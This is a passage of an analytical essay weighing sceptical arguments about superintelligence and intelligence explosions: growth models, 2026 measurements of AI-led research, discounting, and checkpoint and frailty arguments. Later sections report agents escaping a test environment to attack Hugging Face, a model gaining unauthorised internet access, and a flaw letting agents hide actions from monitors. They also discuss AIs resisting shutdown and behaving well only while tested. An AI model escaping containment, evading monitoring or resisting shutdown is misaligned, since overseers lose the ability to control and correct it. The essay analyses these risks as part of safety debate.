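Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence, I, by one unit. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, and p is the exponent when that rate is proportional to I^p. If the AI supplies the effort, optimisation power is proportional to I, so constant recalcitrance gives p = 1. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of I, p is 0.5, and if it falls as 1/I, p is 2. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I in his explosive case, partly because hardware had improved so steadily. Thorstad objects that hardware improved steadily only because the effort put into it kept growing.

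This objection is weaker than it looks. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number added each year rose by the same factor, while the effort rose eighteenfold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, or roughly as I^(−0.8), where I is the transistor count. That would make p about 1.8, and growth would still be explosive.

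Thorstad therefore needs his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. This is very plausible, because if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh also expects diminishing returns. His paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives an example like Yudkowsky's fading chain reaction, in which each improvement is half the size of the one before and the total gain stays limited. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that shrinking steps can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … He is right, but this series takes 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20, so the growth would not be explosive unless the steps also got much quicker.

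Progress can speed up even as discoveries get harder, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty does. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips to run another one.

### Bottlenecks and limits

Adding researchers doesn't help much when the process depends on a step they can't speed up. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process gets only ten times faster, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, with human code review becoming the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

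Such a limit lasts only until somebody removes the bottleneck. If AI also took over nine-tenths of the slow part, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Whether self-improvement stalls therefore depends on whether there is a step that AI can't take over or speed up, and a critic has to identify one.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that the need for experiments limits how much greater intelligence can speed up progress. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In his view, nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because that takes experiments, and cells grow at their own speed. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

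This is a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would quickly cure ageing, but a weaker one to self-improvement, because experiments on AI run on computers. They still need a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into the final training of models and 90% into experiments. Even if researchers had unlimited ideas, they would have to wait for chips to test them.

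Intelligence could also have an upper limit. Kelly asks why we can't already be at the maximum. Walsh makes the weaker claim that there is little reason to think the limits are far above us. But a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy from a few meals a day, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit. Chess programs long ago surpassed the best human players, so in chess, at least, we were nowhere near the limit.

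Walsh argues from computational complexity that some problems get harder faster than computers can improve. If every extra item on a list doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. Some problems have no general solution at all, however fast the computer is. But people face the same limits. Delivery companies can't always find the shortest route for a large fleet, so they settle for a good one. A superintelligence would only need to find better routes than we do.

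### Is self-improvement a separate skill?

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that believers confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. In the 2010s, deep learning made computers much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve deep learning, because recognising speech didn't help computers do it. People aren't very good at improving themselves either, since learning a particular skill is much easier than learning how to learn.

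Yampolskiy considers this probably the best of Walsh's objections. He answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly everything, including AI research. That is true of a finished superintelligence, but the dispute is about how one would come to exist. It is more relevant that AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. A language model can at least edit the training program for the next model, which a speech recogniser couldn't do.

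Thorstad makes a related criticism of Chalmers's assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than the average person and helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design anything similar. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It might show that p was high in the 1940s, but not that it would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

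Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is just one part of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, which links what a person could compute, given unlimited time and paper, to what a universal computing machine could. But the thesis can't explain why the human level would be a tipping point, because a cheap laptop is also a universal machine, apart from its finite memory, and it has never redesigned itself. The threshold that matters is the ability to do AI research, which lies near the human level because humans currently do that research. Walsh allows that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point, so his disagreement with his opponents here is fairly small.

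His "fast thinking dog" argument, which draws on Vinge's thought experiment, is that a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. Yampolskiy suspects that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decently, though he admits that this is speculation. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that an AI system might have better ways of representing the world, and so improve in quality as well as speed. Speed is also of little use to a dog because dogs can't do research, but a machine that could do useful research would gain a great deal from doing a year's work in a week.

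### Can one number stand for intelligence?

The first and most basic of Kelly's five objections is that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. There is no correct way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, and a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Three of his other objections are that neither human minds nor AI systems are general-purpose, that imitating human thought in silicon will be too expensive, and that no dimension of intelligence increases without limit. The remaining objection is his point about thinkism.

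Riemer and Peter made a similar objection, and the reply is again that people can still compare minds domain by domain. Kelly answers that engineering always involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many things tolerably and nothing especially well, and two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But he also points out that all machines together can. A company could likewise combine many specialised AI systems, and if the combination did better than people in nearly every domain, it wouldn't matter much whether anyone called it one mind.

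Muehlhauser (2012) defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve one's goals across many domains with limited resources, which avoids ranking minds. This definition is useful, but it gives no method for combining results from different domains into one number.

The choice of scale also affects p. Walsh notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad's evidence has the same problem. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. The usual measure of chess strength, the Elo rating, is itself logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the expected odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in rating and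 exponentially in odds. Neither scale is the "real" one. (A change to a logarithmic scale wouldn't get rid of every explosion, since the curve for p = 2 would still become infinite at year 10.)

The problem is smaller if I means only the ability to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps with AI research, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient while remaining mediocre at nursing or diplomacy. That would be close to the explosion of new and uneven kinds of thinking that Kelly expects.

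Efficiency is also easier to measure than intelligence, because researchers can record how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that matching the standard OpenAI's GPT-2 reached in 2019 took 700 times less computing power by 2026, an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

### "Mere logical possibility"

Dubhashi and Lappin complain that much or all of the case for existential risk from superintelligence "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Superintelligent machines are logically possible, but so are many other threats. Before acting on a threat, people need a decent estimate of the risk and some understanding of what causes it. Dubhashi and Lappin think scientists have both for climate change but neither for superintelligence. They judge its probability to be exceedingly small, at least in the foreseeable future.

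Thorstad similarly says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Fast growth today isn't enough, because fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

The demand for evidence is fair, and in 2017 there wasn't much. Dubhashi and Lappin were right that no learning algorithm then worked in a loop of self-improvement. But they also wrote that a meaningful estimate of the probability was difficult to compute, which makes it hard to be confident that the probability is tiny. Their observation that AI advances in irregular spurts that nobody anticipates is a reason to doubt a smooth curve towards superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the next spurt is far away.

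### AI research by AI in 2026

Some of the evidence they asked for now exists, though most of it comes from inside one company. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an outside test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

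These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. An assistant who wrote a quarter of a report might not have saved anyone a day. METR did estimate speed, and its estimate was that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. That estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own capability index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

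Estimates had been rising all autumn. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares METR's figure with two from Anthropic's reports: at least 1.5 in the September report published with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later report for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. But a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI did 55% of the work twelve times faster and the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even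 an infinite speed-up of that 55% would give only a factor of 2.2, so any further gain would have to come from the other 45%.

Cunningham and colleagues came closest to estimating p. In their model, as in the equation above, research can fizzle out, grow exponentially or accelerate by itself. They calibrated the model with Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that engineers reported suggested that the figure had been about 9% since companies launched coding agents. The loop therefore had about three-fifths of the necessary strength, but it appeared to be getting stronger.

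In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that also points to diminishing returns. AI progress has accelerated, but each further step has cost more, and new ideas are probably becoming harder to find.

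The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, according to Smith. He expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from unreliable addition to serious proofs in about three years. He thinks both fields have many easy problems that nobody has had the patience to work through. That seems right for finding small improvements to a program, but it is less convincing for discoveries that need large experiments, because work in mathematics doesn't have to wait for a cluster of chips.

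### What the measurements show about p

Both published estimates of the loop's strength put p below 1 in September 2026. METR's report two months later does not necessarily contradict them, although it showed that growth had roughly doubled. In the model, an accelerating growth rate means that p is above 1, but the model holds k constant, and in reality k can change.

In the earlier example with p = 0.5, growth has slowed to 6.7% a year by year 10. If a new tool then doubled k, growth would jump to 13.3%, faster than ever before, and observers might think an explosion had begun. But growth would then slow again, falling back to 10% after five years. Coding agents could be a tool of this kind. A single year of faster progress is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is a better tool or a self-sustaining loop.

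Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to cause some growth spurts because it helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the first. The total may fall quickly from 100 units towards 50, but it can't fall below 50 until AI or people improve the second step.

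Values of p close to 1 are also hard to tell apart. With k = 0.1, capability after ten years is 2.59 if p is 0.9, and 2.87 if p is 1.1. Noticing the difference would require very accurate scores, even though capability becomes infinite in year 100 if p is 1.1 and always stays finite if p is 0.9.

The measurements also come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR warned that its index might therefore overstate real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025, its baseline, might have been unusually slow, and said that progress could speed up more than the estimate implied as AI took over more research tasks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, largely agreed with the report. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's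 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder. But that isn't strong evidence, since world population growth hadn't flattened in 1960 either. The critics' evidence is also incomplete, because p can rise. It was probably close to zero when AI could only recognise speech, and it would jump if AI learned to choose good research questions. A loop at three-fifths of the necessary strength could stay there for decades or pass the threshold next year.

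### Superintelligence without an explosion

People can keep improving AI even if self-improvement never sustains itself. Companies can buy more chips and hire more researchers, partly with revenue from AI products. Despite his objections, Walsh predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, though he thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Smith, who says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

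A slower arrival would still affect the danger. Thorstad argues that without an intelligence explosion, it would be harder for one system to take control of the world, because competitors would have time to catch up and people would have time to learn and respond. He also thinks that anyone who expects catastrophe from less powerful machines has to explain in detail how they could destroy humanity, since even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. These are good reasons to fear a slow superintelligence less than a sudden one, but they depend on people using the extra time. Walsh wanted planning for AI's effects on work and war to start immediately.

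## The claim that a distant danger can wait

Even if superintelligence is decades away, as many experts still think, it might be a mistake to ignore it until then. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell responded by asking whether that was any reason to ignore a catastrophic risk.

People who think a distant danger can wait usually have one of four reasons. They may believe that future losses count for less than present ones, that nobody can do useful safety work before superintelligent systems exist, that small failures will give plenty of warning, or that people will step in at some point.

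### Discounting the future

Economists usually give a cost less weight the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss one year from now counts for 1/1.03, or about 97%, of the same loss today. In general, a probability p of a loss of size L in t years, at a discount rate r, has a present value of

pL / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 10% chance of a loss of size 1 is equivalent to a loss of 0.074 today if the danger is 10 years off, and 0.031 if it is 40 years off. The extra thirty years reduce the concern by a little more than half, so much of it remains. The table shows the same risk at other rates and distances.

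| Discount rate | 10 years off | 40 years off | 200 years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.014 |
| 3% | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |
| 7% | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.0000001 |

Discounting can therefore justify ignoring a large danger if it is centuries away, as Ng suggested, or if the discount rate is high, but not if the danger is a few decades away and the rate is ordinary.

It is also doubtful that the ordinary discount rate applies to survival. Economists discount money partly because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them, and partly because money invested today grows. Neither reason makes a death in 2066 less bad than a death in 2026. Someone who is 20 now will be 60 then, and will presumably still want to live. A better reason for discounting survival is that something else might destroy civilisation first, but this supports only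 a low rate unless such a disaster is quite likely.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

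That would be the right sum only if money could remove the whole risk. Jones's main calculation is more cautious, and assumes that:

- AI carries a one-off 1% risk of killing everyone, ten years from now;
- no amount of money could remove more than half of that risk;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- people discount the future at about 1% a year;
- future generations count for nothing.

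On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $13,000 per person per year. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the danger is 20 years off, the best level falls to 10.2% a year, partly because the spending can be spread over more years.

Jones didn't claim to know the right assumptions, so he also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in about a third of the runs it was zero, generally because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

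The model gives less reason to worry about very distant dangers than these figures suggest. Its typical person is 40 and has 40 years left to live, so they have less to lose the later the danger comes. Extending Jones's formula gives about 5% of GDP a year for a risk 30 years off and nothing for one 40 years off. A selfish middle-aged voter could reasonably ignore a superintelligence due in 2066, but their children would still have reason to worry about it. Jones found that counting one future generation as large as the present one raised his main figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

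The effectiveness of the spending is the least certain of Jones's numbers. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But people knew roughly how to avoid a virus, whereas the effect of a trillion dollars of AI safety research is unknown. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend drops to zero if spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Someone who says that nothing useful can be done yet is in effect claiming that the true figure is below that threshold.

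### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made this objection in a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023). He compared work on specific safety mechanisms for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He had no problem with raising awareness or exploring the possibilities, but he thought engineers could make something safe only once they knew what it was.

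Littman gave more detailed reasons two years later, in a conversation that the blogger jefftk summarised in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He expected AGI eventually, but only after many breakthroughs. Deep learning had turned out to be more brittle than he expected. When he tried to reproduce published results, they often depended on getting a number of settings just right. He also worried that people who studied AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with one another but untested against the world. He said that research into telling machines what we want was worth doing for today's systems, but he didn't think it would help with AGI, because in his view we know nothing about what AGI will look like.

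The usual answer is that preparation takes time. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell imagines that astronomers find a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. When to start depends on how long the work takes as well as when the danger arrives. If the safety work takes 15 years and superintelligence is 25 years off, the work must begin within 10 years.

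Uncertainty makes the deadline for starting the work earlier. Suppose the work might take 10, 15 or 25 years and superintelligence might arrive in 15, 25 or 40 years, with all nine combinations equally likely. If the work starts now, it finishes too late in only one of the nine cases. If it starts in ten years, which the middle estimates seem to allow, it finishes too late in four.

A sceptic can reply that an asteroid is much easier to prepare for. Astronomers can calculate its path, and in 2022 NASA practised deflecting one by crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid. Nobody knows how a superintelligence would be designed, so early safety work may focus on the wrong design. An engineer who set out in 1900 to make air travel safe might have spent twenty years on airships. Some of that work, such as improving weather forecasts, would also have helped aeroplane passengers, but work on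 gas bags would not.

Another of Russell's comparisons fits this uncertainty better. According to TIME, he imagines aliens emailing humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and getting an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. We would know very little about these aliens, but most of us would want to do something before they landed.

The risk of waste is a reason to spend less on early work, but not necessarily to spend nothing. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending by Jones's calculation falls from 15.8% to 7.2%. The risk of waste also depends on what the money buys. Training researchers, or giving a regulator the power to inspect laboratories, would probably be useful for many AI designs, while a detailed control mechanism might suit only one. Littman's objection is strongest against detailed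 mechanisms, which were his main target.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer Littman by pointing to the large number of papers that safety researchers have published. This is a weak answer, because those papers may all concern the wrong technology. A better answer is that since 2017 researchers have gained AI systems that write software and carry out long tasks, so they can test their ideas instead of relying on deduction alone. If superintelligence develops out of these systems, its early forms already exist. If LeCun is right that it needs a different method, part of Littman's objection still holds.

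jefftk tried to find out how much depended on this. He asked Littman what he would work on if present techniques, with a lot more engineering, were enough for AGI. Littman found the idea so far from his own view that he could hardly imagine it, though he doubted that loss of control would be among the most urgent problems even then.

Airbags came decades after cars. Engineers could develop them that late because a single crash kills only a few people, and they could learn from each one.

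### "Plenty of time"

Many sceptics expect people to learn how to make AI safe as it develops. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in a 2017 *Scientific American* article, "Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet", that AI was developing slowly enough for people to add checks at each stage. He concluded that we have "plenty of time" to build fail-safe systems. He also noted that no prediction of the apocalypse has come true so far.

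That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. It is fair evidence against people who predict smaller catastrophes, since those would have left survivors to count them. Shermer's other premise, that AI develops more slowly than people predict, was reasonable in 2017, but forecasters have since often underestimated AI's progress on tests.

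The AI researcher Rohin Shah put the case for early warnings more carefully in a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He thought AI systems would probably fail in ways that didn't cause extinction before they failed in ways that did, and that people would presumably learn from the earlier failures. He gave the example of fairness, which attracted a great deal of research once somebody noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly.

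Shah added the condition that people would have to learn from a failure and "not just hack around it". A company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice might block the question that prompted it without fixing the underlying fault, so the next failure would look like a new problem.

An early failure is also a useful warning only if it resembles the later one. Unfair decisions by software show up in statistics because the software makes them every day. An AI system capable enough to understand that people are testing it might behave well until it no longer had to, which would make its good record misleading. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that nobody knows how quickly a system would go from minor failures to major ones. They compare waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire, and think it safer to prepare for the worst case.

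### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Warnings only help if someone can act on them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI system was trying to exterminate them, and whether they wouldn't then turn off the computers. The psychologist Steven Pinker has offered "don't build one" as an even simpler way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer.

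The philosopher Torben Swoboda and his co-authors turned remarks like these into an explicit argument. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control over the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
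3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into computer systems, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Russell explains why it might do this without any will to live. A machine cannot achieve its goal if someone turns it off, so staying on helps it succeed. He compares saying "just switch it off" to saying that we could beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

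In a 2023 essay that Swoboda and colleagues used as a source, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would protect people because it would need them to supply its chips and energy, much as we need plants for oxygen. But that need would end once machines could supply these themselves. A superintelligence could also protect people without leaving them free, as farmers do with cattle.

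Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint, deciding whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. For it to work, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and everyone able to build it would have to hold back. The researchers doubt that either would happen. New abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly, and developers still understand little about how their models work inside. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, no leading laboratory joined.

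Having several checkpoints also adds less safety than it may appear to, because the chances of missing each one probably aren't independent. A government that believes a rival is about to build a superintelligence first has the same reason to ignore every checkpoint. If people had an even chance of missing each of five checkpoints, and the chances were independent, they would miss all five about 3% of the time. If one such belief caused all the misses, the chance of missing all five could be close to one half.

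Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that people *can* prevent the danger, not that they will. Somebody has to watch for each checkpoint, with tests that work and the authority to order a stop, and setting this up takes years. The argument is therefore a better reason to start preparing than to wait. Russell makes a similar point about Pinker, who trusts the "culture of safety" in advanced societies to deal with AI. When such a culture works, Russell says, it consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them.

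### The Argument from Human Frailty

Other critics think that people are the real source of danger. Engineers overlook things, users trust software too much, and regulators listen to whoever lobbies hardest. Swoboda and colleagues call these ordinary limitations human frailty, and set out the argument as follows:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is true, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailty.
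3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailty.
4. There are good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

This would make waiting quite comfortable. Governments and companies could work on present carelessness, and safety from superintelligence would come as a by-product.

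Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing carelessness would prevent many serious harms. They object mainly to step 5, because having one good way to reduce a risk doesn't show that a second is unnecessary. A defender would have to show that doing both would take too many resources. People may also need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which frailties matter.

They raise a different problem with step 1. Many researchers, each working responsibly, might publish results that become dangerous only in combination. A defender of step 1 can call this a collective frailty because somebody should have noticed the danger. But if every technological disaster counts as human frailty once we trace it back far enough, step 1 is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

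People may also be able to improve only so far. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun, two of the most respected AI researchers, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be this wrong, better training and tighter procedures may not be enough.

### The events of July to September 2026

In July 2026, agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete a cybersecurity test, and nobody had intended the attack. Agents had caused an outage inside the company earlier that month.

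OpenAI then slowed down several times. In August it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). In September it paused training again, until October 1, after another research model gained limited access to the internet. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

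So far, events have gone as Shermer and Shah expected. A warning came well before anything like extinction, and people acted on it. The response was also better than Swoboda and colleagues had reason to expect after 2023, since a leading company twice stopped training and gave up a planned release. But these were short pauses by one company. The checkpoint before superintelligence would require every company and country capable of building it to stop, perhaps for years.

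People also took time to understand the warnings. The outage in early July did not prevent the attack, and the August pause did not prevent the September escape.

Schmidt was right that people would notice, but OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Whether a week matters depends on how fast the damage grows. In a week, damage that grows by 10% a day roughly doubles, while damage that doubles every day becomes 128 times as large. OpenAI could still shut these agents down, which is reassuring about similarly capable systems but doesn't test whether people could shut down a superintelligence.

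There was other unauthorised activity besides the attack. By late October, OpenAI's review of its models' behaviour had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

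Human frailty clearly played a part in the July attack. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and it trusted the closed environment to contain them. More ordinary caution might well have prevented the attack, as the Argument from Human Frailty would lead us to expect. But before OpenAI resumed training on October 1, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the rebuilt environment, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could design that exercise only by taking seriously the possibility that an AI system would try to escape, which is the kind of scenario that needs few resources according to the argument.

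## The claim that fear of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Critics who make the distraction argument say that attention to future AI catastrophe draws time, money and attention away from present harms, and that the people AI already harms lose out. Talagala's title also puts present AI first, but the distraction argument goes further, because it implies that worrying about superintelligence is itself harmful.

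Experts raised this concern before ChatGPT came out. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022, they called stories about superintelligence important but feared they might distract from the pressing issues of the day. One thought Bostrom's book had wonderful stories, but added that being easy to talk about doesn't necessarily make a risk the greatest one.

### What critics say people neglect

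*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article by the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, lists many harms, including wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

Even fairly accurate face recognition software can cause wrongful arrests. Suppose police compare a thief's photo with a database of a million faces, a fifth of them from a minority group. The software wrongly matches one face in 100,000 from the majority and five in 100,000 from the minority. A search will then return about eight innocent people from the majority and ten from the minority. An officer who trusts the software too much could arrest any of them.

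Bender and Hanna also worry about misinformation. Language models produce text that sounds authoritative whether or not it is true, and the more of it there is, the harder it is to find trustworthy sources. Many of their other concerns are about work. Contractors, often poorly paid, label disturbing material so that chatbots can learn to avoid it. Some employers lay off staff and then rehire them at lower wages to correct the software's mistakes.

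Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and three co-authors, including Bender, wrote a statement in reply to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause (DAIR Institute, 2023). Concentrated power is a main theme of the statement. They argue that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media, and the growing power of a few companies. They want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they want the people most affected, such as gig workers and migrants at automated borders, to have a say.

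### How the fear is supposed to distract

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, it gave two main reasons. The first was that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings technology companies more investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's comparison of doomsday talk to "a magician's sleight of hand".

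Gebru suspects that the warnings are a deliberate diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies, and she doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, also suspects an attempt to divert attention, according to Fortune (2023). Frederike Kaltheuner, then at Human Rights Watch, made a case that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She wanted people to concentrate on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy, instead of speculative ones.

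Executives' motives matter less than they may seem to, because a company could be right about extinction even if it warns of it for selfish reasons, and a sincere warning could still draw attention away from wrongful arrests. The suspicion of selfish motives also doesn't fit everyone who is worried. Stuart Russell, for example, is a university professor who was giving such warnings long before ChatGPT.

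### Acemoglu's op-ed and Alexander's reply

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a related argument in a 2021 *Washington Post* op-ed called "The AI we should fear is already here". MIT News summarises it as a call for oversight of how people apply AI, which was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate. Acemoglu also wrote that we should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now", and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

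Scott Alexander replied to Acemoglu's op-ed in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. He thought the op-ed amounted to saying that AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous later. He objected that this was like arguing that because climate change is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, nobody needs to worry that it could cause mass famine by 2100.

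The point can be put in terms of probability. Let N be the fact that AI does harm now, and F the claim that superintelligence will one day do far greater harm. N is evidence against F only if

P(F | N) < P(F)

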